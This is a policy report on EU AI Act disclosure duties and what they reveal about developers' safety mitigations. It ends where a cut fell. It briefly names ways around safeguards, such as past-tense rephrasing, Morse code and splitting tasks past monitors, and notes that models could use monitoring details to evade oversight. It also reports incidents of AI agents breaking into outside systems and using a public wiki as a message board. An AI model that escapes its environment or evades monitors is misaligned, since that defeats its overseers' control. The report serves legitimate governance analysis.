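# What Mandatory Disclosure Reveals About AI Developers' Safety Methods

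## What it means to know a developer's safety methods

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can help people do harm and can misbehave without anyone intending it. The companies that build them try to reduce these risks through steps called mitigations, which range from removing dangerous material from the training data to blocking a bad answer before it reaches the user. Until recently, each company decided how much to tell outsiders about its mitigations, and most told little. Since 2025, laws in the European Union and several US states have required the largest developers to describe some of this work, partly to regulators in confidence and partly to the public. Information can also come from government testers, outside auditors and employees who report concerns.

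How much an outsider learns by any of these routes depends on the level of detail. A company can truthfully write that it trains its model to refuse dangerous requests while leaving out everything an outside engineer would need to copy the training or find its weak spots.

### How developers train a large model

Training sets the billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that make up a model of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages, which overlap in practice.

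Developers first collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. They clean it by deleting duplicates, filtering out some harmful content and trying to balance topics and languages. The model then processes billions or trillions of examples in a stage called pre-training. A language model usually predicts the next word of a text, and when the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to make a better one more likely. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been trained in how to handle a user's request.

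In post-training, developers train the model further. Supervised fine-tuning uses chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a scoring process rewards the good ones and penalises the bad. The scores may reflect people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, whether the answer is correct. Developers then build the model into a product with a chat window, web access and filters, release it, and continue to monitor and update it. ChatGPT, for instance, is the product built around the model GPT-5.

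### The main kinds of mitigation

Developers can intervene at each of these stages. The table below draws on the survey of safeguards in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and on the examples in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act. This report uses the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the chapter. The everyday examples in the table are illustrations.

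| Kind | What the developer does | Everyday example | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes harmful material before training | Staff take detailed virology papers out of the training text | Filters make errors at scale, and work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours |
| Refusal training | Trains the model to decline certain requests | A user asks how to make a bomb from household materials and the chatbot declines | Simple rephrasing, such as putting the request in the past tense, can get round it |
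| Adversarial training | Attacks its own model, then trains the model to resist those attacks | A tester hides a forbidden request in Morse code; the next version recognises it and declines | Attackers keep finding new methods |
| Unlearning | Trains the model to lose a specific ability | An image generator stops being able to produce realistic nudes | The ability may return, and other abilities may suffer |
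| Input and output filters | Runs a separate program that screens what users type and what the model writes | The program stops a reply containing a recipe for nerve gas before it appears on screen | Filters need extra computing power and fail against some attacks |
| Monitoring | Watches how people use the model, its written reasoning or its internal signals | An account that keeps asking how to break into bank computers loses access | Users can split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces |
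| Access limits | Restricts who can use the model, or what the model can touch | A model that is good at finding software flaws goes first to vetted security firms | Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them |

None of these is reliable alone, so developers combine them, which engineers call defence in depth. A developer may train a model to refuse harmful requests and also filter both the user's input and the model's output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attacks on leading models succeeded less often in 2025 than in 2024, but still at a high rate.

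### Why outsiders want to know

In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The case for releasing such a model depends on the safeguards, since the model itself may well be able to give that help. Anyone who wants to check that case has to know what the safeguards are, not just that they exist.

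Knowing developers' safety methods also helps outside researchers decide what to work on. For example, some research uses AI systems to help human raters judge answers too complex for them to assess unaided. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public does not know how far developers use such methods to train their most advanced models. A researcher who finds a flaw in one of these methods therefore cannot tell whether it affects a product with hundreds of millions of users or only laboratory experiments. The researcher also cannot repeat the training to find out, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

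It is also unclear how much published safety research the companies use. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on adding texts about well-behaved AI to a model's training data, argues that developers are more likely to adopt a technique when it is simple to implement and reduces the model's general ability only slightly. It advises researchers to fit their work into developers' existing training. This is sound advice, but it is hard to follow for researchers who haven't seen how developers train their models.

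A developer's adoption of a safety method sometimes becomes public. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of papers, reported in its January edition that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both deployed activation probes. These are small detectors that take little compute and read a model's internal signals for signs that a user is trying to get round its safeguards. In other cases, the public information is too vague to trace what a developer adopted. Amazon has a safety framework, a standing document on how a developer assesses and mitigates severe risks across its models. In a passage reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Amazon describes "borrowing learnings presented by other academic institutions" at conferences, but does not name the learnings, the institutions or the models that benefited.

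### Why developers keep their methods secret

Competition is one reason developers keep their safety methods secret. Training recipes are trade secrets, and the safety part is hard to separate from the rest because the same post-training makes a model both harmless and useful. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) consider it legitimate for developers to worry about exposing proprietary workflows to rivals. Their paper, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, is a proposal about the models that companies use in their own research.

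Disclosure can also weaken security, because an attacker who knows what a filter looks for can write text that gets past it. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could use a description of how it is monitored to evade that monitoring.

Fear of liability also discourages disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, notes that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Publishing the results of risk tests can likewise invite suits from customers whom those risks later harm. Withholding this information can protect a company from unfounded claims, but it can also hide real misconduct, such as training on unlicensed work.

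These motives do not explain the whole pattern. IBM scored 95 out of 100 and earned every point for openness about data, computing and training methods, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none of those points. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's own choice is a core factor. But IBM probably had less to lose by publishing, since it put the total cost of one of its Granite 3 models at $10 million, a small fraction of what a leading model costs. The disclosures on security are stronger evidence. Anthropic and Google cite security when they withhold other items, yet both published enough about how they protect their weights from theft to earn the point for it. A company can apparently describe some of its protections and still keep attackers out.

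### Four questions to ask of any disclosure

Disclosures range from a paragraph on a website to a confidential file with a regulator. Four questions allow a reader to compare them:

1. Did the developer address the risk?
2. What kind of mitigation did it use?
3. How did it build the mitigation?
4. How well does the mitigation work?

Suppose a company writes, in the document it publishes with a new model, "To reduce biological risks, we trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and testing showed strong results." A reader learns that the company used refusal training to address a risk, but "biological risks" could mean anything from bad medical advice to a pandemic.

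The company does not explain how it built the refusal training. It does not say who wrote the dangerous requests, how many there were, or which languages they were in. It also leaves out whether it showed the model examples of good refusals or rewarded refusals through reinforcement learning, and where and why it drew the line between a vaccine researcher's question and a poisoner's. All of this is construction detail, meaning information on the data, training steps, design choices and reasons behind a mitigation. The company reports "strong results" from the training but gives no measurement, so the phrase could mean that the model refused 99% of plainly worded requests, or that it withstood weeks of attack by specialists. The company also does not report how often the model now refuses harmless questions.

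A safety claim sometimes depends on the details of how a method was built. Researchers have found that chatbots are more likely to comply with harmful requests in languages that are scarce in their training data, so a tester with a list of the languages in the refusal data would know where to look first. Monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is a clearer example. This monitoring can catch harmful plans, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a model trained to produce innocent-looking reasoning can learn to mislead the monitor. Two companies could therefore have identical monitors and describe them identically, and a reader would still need to know how each model was trained to judge which monitor to trust.

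Wan and colleagues asked companies for much of this information about their flagship models as of May 2025. Eight of the 13 companies listed the mitigations they applied in post-training, and five matched those mitigations to particular risks. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well the mitigations worked, and no company released the code and prompts that would let an outsider repeat them.

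None of the index's indicators on model mitigations measures whether developers disclose how they built those mitigations. Its 34 indicators on data, computing and training methods come closer to measuring this. Anthropic and OpenAI, which were among the most open companies on mitigations, each earned at most three of those 34 points.

### Three audiences

A company may answer a question for one reader and refuse it to another, so it matters who receives a disclosure.

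A regulator is a public body with legal authority to receive information, such as California's Office of Emergency Services or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign the EU code give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework and a report on each model, and EU law requires the office to keep them confidential.

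A vetted outsider is an auditor, evaluator or researcher to whom the developer gives conditional access, often under a non-disclosure agreement. The EU code provides for independent evaluators who can test a model as sold and in the version with the fewest mitigations. An evaluator can compare the two to measure how well the mitigations work without learning how the developer made them.

The public is everyone else, including rival companies, would-be attackers and most academic safety researchers. Its main sources are published safety frameworks and the system cards that developers release with new models to describe their testing, risks and mitigations.

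Charnock and colleagues would give the public high-level summaries and share sensitive detail with regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. This would address much of the concern about rivals and attackers. It would do little for a university researcher who wants to know which methods are in use, because they would see only the summary.

### The instruments so far

The rules behind these disclosures began as promises, some of which legislators later turned into law. The dates for company frameworks below come from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

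- July 2023: leading US developers make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration; sixteen companies eventually sign.
- September 2023: the first safety framework by an AI company appears.
- May 2024: sixteen companies agree at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks; twelve frameworks are public by December 2025.
- August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force.
- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the US body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
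- July 2025: the European Commission publishes the code of practice.
- August 2025: the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models begin to apply.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, in force from January 2026.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act.
- 2026: Illinois adds a law of its own on frontier developers.
- August 2026: the Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models begin.

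## What the EU AI Act makes developers document

The EU AI Act sets two levels of duty for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task and that other companies can build into their own products. Article 53 covers all of these models. Article 55 adds duties for those with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission, the rules apply to models offered in the EU wherever the developer is located and whether or not it charges for them.

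Under Article 53, a developer must keep technical documentation on its model, give a shorter set of information to the companies that build on it, and adopt a policy on EU copyright law. It must also write a summary of the content it used for training, which is the only one of these four documents that the Act requires it to publish. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip the technical documentation and the information for other companies, unless the model has systemic risk.

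Article 55 mostly regulates conduct. It requires the developer to evaluate its model, including through adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model from theft. Annex XI lists what the developer must document.

### What every developer must record

Section 1 of the EU AI Act's Annex XI applies to general-purpose models of any size. It requires developers to document basic facts about the model, such as its intended tasks, release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters. Developers must also describe how they made the model, including its "training methodologies and techniques" and "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", and state what they designed it to optimise for.

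These requirements cover how a model is built. Suppose a company rewards its chatbot for refusing to explain how to grow anthrax, and also for helping a student with an essay on the history of anthrax. Both rewards are part of what the model is optimised for, and the company's reasons for drawing the line between them are a design rationale. But section 1 does not mention safety, so a developer could fill the entry with its choices about architecture and computing efficiency and describe the refusals in one sentence.

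The entry on data is more specific. It covers where the data came from, how many data points there were, how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered them, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and bias. A company that removes virology papers from its training text would have to describe that filtering here. The remaining entries cover computing power, training time and energy use.

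The Act requires all of this only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". A small company can therefore document a modest translation model briefly. The phrase also implies that the developer of a model that might help someone make a weapon should provide more detail.

### The extra section for the most capable models

Section 2 applies only to models with systemic risk. The developer must describe in detail how it evaluated the model, including the results, criteria and metrics. "Where applicable", it must also describe its adversarial testing, "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning", and the system architecture, meaning how the software components feed into one another.

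Alignment here means making a model behave as its developer intends, usually through fine-tuning. It includes refusal training, adversarial training and unlearning. No other requirement in the EU, California, New York or Illinois laws comes closer to making a developer explain how it made its model safe. Most disclosure rules concern risks, test results or the existence of safeguards, but this item covers the training itself. Together with the evaluation results, a full answer would show what kind of mitigation the developer used, how the developer built it and how well it works, which are the last three of the four questions.

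The Act does not make clear how much detail developers must give, partly because it does not define "where applicable". The phrase may excuse only developers that did not adapt their models. Every leading developer fine-tunes its models, so all of them would have to answer under this reading. A company might instead argue that it can judge which adaptations are relevant enough to include. The stricter reading fits the text better, because the annex also uses the phrase for system architecture, where it most naturally means "if the model has one".

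The grammar is a bigger problem. The annex requires a description of "the measures put in place for the purpose of conducting" adversarial testing, then mentions model adaptations after a comma. A developer could read this as a duty to describe the adaptations themselves, or only the measures for carrying them out. Under the second reading, it could describe its alignment team's staffing and sign-off procedures without describing the training data. That reading fits poorly with section 1, which already requires developers of much weaker models to document their training techniques and design choices.

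The item on model adaptations may not cover input and output filters, because they leave the model's weights unchanged. Filters fit better under system architecture, where a developer would have to show where a filter is placed but perhaps not how it was trained or what it detects.

The Commission could clear up some of this without a new law, because Article 53 allows it to amend Annexes XI and XII "in light of evolving technological developments". Alignment methods have changed enough since 2024 to give it a reasonable case for doing so, though a developer might object that rewording an ambiguous sentence is not a response to new technology.

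### Who sees which part

The EU's code of practice includes a Model Documentation Form, which turns the general requirements into a list of fields. The form shows whether each field is intended for the AI Office, national authorities, or downstream developers, the companies that build products on the model. Annex XII of the Act sets the minimum information that downstream developers must receive.

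| Information | AI Office and national authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, licence | On request | Yes |
| Architecture, types of input and output | On request | Yes |
| Type and origin of training data, how the developer cleaned and filtered it | On request | Yes |
| How the developer selected the data, checks for unsuitable sources and bias | On request | No |
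| Training stages and techniques, key design choices and the reasons for them | On request | No |
| Computing power, training time, energy use | On request | No |

A firm that uses another company's model to build a symptom checker for hospitals can therefore learn roughly what the model was trained on. It has no right to learn how the developer taught the model to handle a question about a lethal dose of painkillers, even though patients may depend on the answer. The public can see the form only if the developer chooses to publish it.

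Even regulators may not learn much from the form alone. The suggested length for each answer is a few hundred words at most, including in the fields on training and design choices. That is enough to name the main stages of training and give a reason for each, but far too little for an engineer to repeat the work. The form also follows section 1 of Annex XI, so it has no separate field for alignment. Companies that sign the code deal with systemic risk mainly in the Model Report, which they send to the AI Office for each model. Under Article 55, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, companies that do not sign must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance".

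Developers keep the technical documentation themselves instead of filing it in Brussels when they release a model, and officials see it only on request, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) points out. Without a request, nobody outside the company would know whether its account of its alignment training was excellent or bad. Article 78 requires officials to keep confidential anything the company hands over.

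### What the AI Office can do with a request

The AI Office has been able to compel answers from developers since 2 August 2026, a year after these duties began to apply. Developers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). GPT-5 came out five days after the cut-off, so it does not qualify for the extension.

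The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page allows the Commission to request the documentation that a developer drew up under Articles 53 and 55, or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. The second power lets the Commission seek details about safety methods beyond those in the annex and the short answers on the form. If a developer wrote only that it "trained the model to refuse dangerous requests", officials could ask which languages the requests were in and how often the model still complied. They would have to explain why they needed this information to judge whether the company was following the law, and could not demand it just because it would interest researchers.

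Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also prompt a request if it shows that it needs the information for its work. This is one of the few ways scientists outside government could see construction details, though they could not publish them.

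Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or have independent experts do so, either when a developer's documents are not enough to assess compliance or to investigate systemic risk. Officials would then not have to rely on the developer's own measurements of how well its mitigations work. The law firm CMS, writing about draft rules for these evaluations, drew attention to the "breadth of potential access powers". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. It is unclear whether this testing is connected to Article 92.

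Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, restrict a model in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. Cornelißen notes that officials would normally hold a structured dialogue first, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Article 101 sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model, even if the model complies with the rules.

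Reports differ on what happens when a company ignores a request. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, treats a refusal alone as grounds for a fine. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission first sends another request, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores that one too.

The AI Office plans to start with technical talks with developers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "a first tool of choice", and to use these formal powers only where talks fall short. Officials may well get better explanations from talks than from a legal letter, since engineers speak more freely when lawyers aren't drafting their answers. But Article 91's warning about fines applies to formal requests, so a company risks less by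 giving a vague answer in a meeting.

### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, gives the date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler thought understated the request.

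More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests from the Commission (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission did not name them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the recipients included some developers of the "most advanced" models. She said the safety request did not go to every developer because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they had heard from the Commission.

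Accounts of the letters' contents vary. Borak reports that the Commission asked the whole group about safety, security and training. Euractiv describes safety questions for some leading developers and separate copyright questions for more than 30 companies. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, which may explain the difference. Most of the companies probably answered questions about copyright and basic compliance, and a smaller group also had to explain its safety work.

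Virkkunen described four subjects in the safety questions:

- how developers protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor AI systems can steal a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

Two of these, theft protection and monitoring, are mitigations. None concerns how a developer aligns or fine-tunes its models, which section 2 of Annex XI explicitly mentions. Virkkunen was summarising the letters in an interview, so the Commission may also have asked about alignment and fine-tuning or requested the full Annex XI files. But the priorities she described have more to do with security than with how companies train models to be safe.

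As of early December 2026, no company's answers, and no Commission findings based on them, appear to be public. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP carried in The Star, describes the letters as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), reported that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents during testing, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. OpenAI had acknowledged in July that its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models, during a security test. Anthropic had disclosed that its models gained access to three outside organisations during tests.

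Virkkunen said these requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Her August description was so similar that she may have been talking about the same letters. If the requests were new, the AI Office had moved from talks to formal questions within weeks. Either way, it had concluded that two of the most closely watched developers had not voluntarily shared enough.

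### Models that stay inside the company

Some models never reach customers. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face intrusion. If the Act does not cover such a model, OpenAI does not have to keep an Annex XI file on it, and the AI Office has no file to request under Article 91.

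The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, relied on this exemption when he told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes from a test as a product the company has put into service.

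The Act's text can also be read to cover some in-house models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal use is exempt only if it is not essential to a product or service for others, does not affect people's rights, and does not involve a model with systemic risk, a condition that always excludes the most capable models. Article 55, as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, also requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use.

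Whether the rules cover a model used only inside the company depends largely on what it does there. Suppose a developer keeps its strongest model private but has it write code for a chatbot with millions of European users. The model is helping to provide a service to others, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats internal use that is essential to such a service as within the rules. It is much less clear that the rules cover a model that researchers are still testing. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own, and the Act defines putting a system into service by reference to use in the EU. A company that runs an experimental model only on American computers has a good argument that it has not put the model into service.

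The Commission has taken a middle position. An official told Euronews, on condition of anonymity, that it would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. This may work for investigating an accident, but it works badly for documentation, because a developer would have no clear duty to record how it trained the model until the model had escaped.

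### Learning from a blog post

The Hugging Face intrusion also raised doubts about how quickly the EU learns of such events. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

However, Euractiv has also reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. Both accounts can be true if the notice came after the blog post, or if it reached the AI Office but not Parliament. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident, but that the duty may not cover future ones.

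In a later case, OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. Cornelißen quotes him as saying that an incident report must set out precisely what the company plans to do, so a good one should tell officials something about a developer's mitigations, if only after they have failed. Researchers then revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a code library for programmers, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew of that incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

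## The model report under the EU code of practice

Under the EU AI Act, developers hand over their technical documentation only when an official requests it. The EU's code of practice adds a Safety and Security Model Report, which covers one model's severe risks and what the developer has done about them. The AI Office should receive this report without asking, normally by the day the model goes on the market.

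### Who has signed the code

Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, 2025). The chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than with other methods. Under the code's objectives, however, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office could still find that a signatory had broken the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore probably overstates the benefit in calling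 it a "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators will assume a company that follows the code is obeying the law.

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Several others are smaller European firms, such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. According to the Commission's guidance, that chapter is optional for companies that have no model with systemic risk and do not intend to develop one. The list does not show which of the 21 did not sign it.

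Only some signatories therefore have to write Model Reports. The chairs and vice-chairs assumed that the Act's systemic-risk duties would apply to five to 15 companies. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the chapter, they warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to address this.

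Meta declined to sign the code, as MLex reported, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also absent from the Commission's list of signatories. Article 55 still applies to these companies if they offer models with systemic risk in the EU. They have to show the AI Office by other means that they comply, but there is no set format. Meta could rely on its existing safety framework or write something new. Mätzler reports that the AI Office expects non-signatories to comply with the code's three chapters "another way", which suggests that officials will judge all developers against the code.

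Signatories have promised to send the AI Office a report on each model, while non-signatories can wait for the office to request their documents. This is the biggest difference that signing makes to disclosure. MLex reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

### What goes into a Model Report

Before a company releases a chatbot with enough knowledge of virology to help someone grow a dangerous virus, it needs a safety framework that defines levels of risk and outlines the mitigations needed at each. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. The Model Report then explains how the company assessed and reduced the risks of this particular chatbot.

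Measure 7.1 requires the company to give a "high-level description" of the chatbot's architecture and capabilities, and of how it developed the chatbot, including the training method and data. The company also has to specify how it wants the chatbot to behave, including the principles it should follow, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt, which is the instructions the model receives before the user types anything. Officials would learn that the company wants the chatbot to refuse questions about making a virus more contagious. They might learn much less about how the company trained it to refuse, because a few sentences can count as a high-level description.

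Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail its decision to go ahead. The company must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and how much safety margin it left, for instance in case attackers get round its filters. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The virology company might write that its case depends on an output filter and would fail if someone published a reliable way past it. Officials would then know to examine that filter first.

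Measure 7.3 covers most of the evidence. The company must report every evaluation result that helps officials understand the model's systemic risks, and explain the tasks, the scoring and how it drew out the model's full abilities. It must also compare the model's risks when mitigations are in place with its risks when testers draw out its full abilities. Appendix 3 requires the company to test whether its mitigations work as planned, including against deliberate attacks.

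For each relevant evaluation, the company must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Officials can use these to check whether an answer that the company scored as a refusal was one. Five samples are too few to check a success rate, though the AI Office can ask for more. If the model gave dangerous help in one out of 20 answers, five random samples would miss the problem about 77% of the time.

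Measure 7.3 also requires companies to describe "all safety mitigations implemented", how they meet the code's standard, and their limitations. The code's example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to detect. Companies must also outline the new mitigations they plan for future versions of the model.

The standard is in Measure 5.1. Mitigations must be appropriate to the way the company releases the model and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The measure gives eight kinds as examples:

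- filtering and cleaning the training data
- monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and outputs
- changing the model's behaviour, for instance by fine-tuning it to refuse certain requests
- releasing the model in stages, such as to vetted users first
- giving other companies and users tools to reduce the risks
- techniques that give strong quantitative guarantees about how the model will behave
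- techniques that make it safer for AI agents to work alongside one another, such as a way to identify each agent
- newer methods, such as making a model's chain of thought more transparent or stopping it from undermining its other safeguards

Companies can choose among these or use something else. The list gives them common terms for types of mitigation, but some of its categories are broad. For example, refusal training, adversarial training and unlearning would all count as changing the model's behaviour.

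Under Measure 7.4, the company must include any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. A company may go without outside evaluators if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. In either case, it must justify the decision in the report.

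### Filing and updating the report

Measure 7.7 requires the company to give the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market. The company can redact the report only where national security laws require it. It can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report.

The company can also deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay and the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. The interim version must contain the justification for releasing the model and cover developments that could change the wider risk landscape, such as a chain of thought that people find harder to read. It does not have to include the evaluation results or the description of mitigations. Officials could therefore have the company's argument for releasing a chatbot, but not most of the evidence, for about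 three weeks while the public was already using the chatbot.

The AI Office also needs enough experts to read these reports. The chairs and vice-chairs called for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and observed that the AI Office's existing employees constantly faced urgent deadlines. According to Mätzler, the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation.

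Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report if it has reason to believe the report's justification no longer holds, perhaps because of a serious incident or because it has given the model new tools. If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

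OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a looser version of this rule. OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" the report every six months, and considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". This exemption does not depend on the model's behavioural tendencies. If further training made a chatbot more likely to deceive people but no more capable, OpenAI's exemption could apply, while the code's would not. OpenAI would still have to update the report if the change materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risk. The framework is a public summary, so the version the AI Office holds may follow the code more closely.

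Officials can also learn about a mitigation when it fails. The code sets deadlines for the serious incident reports that Article 55 requires. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. It then has until 60 days after resolving the incident to submit its analysis of the causes, including any "failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations".

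### Three depths of description

Besides the Model Report, the code provides for a more detailed description that stays with the developer and a shorter summary for the public.

| | Detailed description (Measure 10.1) | Model Report (Measures 7.1 to 7.7) | Public summary (Measure 10.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads it | AI Office | AI Office | Anyone |
| When they get it | On request | By release, or up to 15 business days later | "If and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks |
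| What it contains on mitigations | A "detailed description" | A description of every safety mitigation, how it meets the code's standard and its limitations | "High-level descriptions" |
| What the developer can leave out | The measure lists no exceptions | Only what national security laws require | Anything that would weaken a mitigation or reveal sensitive commercial information |

Developers must keep the detailed description for at least ten years after release. Measure 10.1 also requires them to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation. If they rely on a method as best practice or state of the art, they must be able to justify that choice. They do not have to collect this information in one place until the AI Office requests it. That saves work, but a company that reconstructs its reasons two years later may give a tidier account than the people who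 made the decision would have.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that safety claims depend on choices such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that developers do not have to disclose these "as decisions". For signatories this is only partly true, since the AI Office can request their key decisions under Measure 10.1. But each company judges for itself which decisions are key and describes them in its own terms, so officials would find it hard to compare two companies. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would help officials write more precise requests.

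The public has a much weaker claim to information. Measure 10.2 does not specify who decides whether a summary is necessary, so in practice the developer makes the first judgement. The developer could argue that the AI Office already has the full report and that publishing a summary would not reduce the risk. Outside researchers could reply that they cannot help find weaknesses in mitigations they do not know about. The developer also does not have to publish a summary for a model that is no riskier than one it has already assessed, which could exempt a smaller, cheaper version of an existing chatbot.

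### How Measure 10.1 compares with Annex XI

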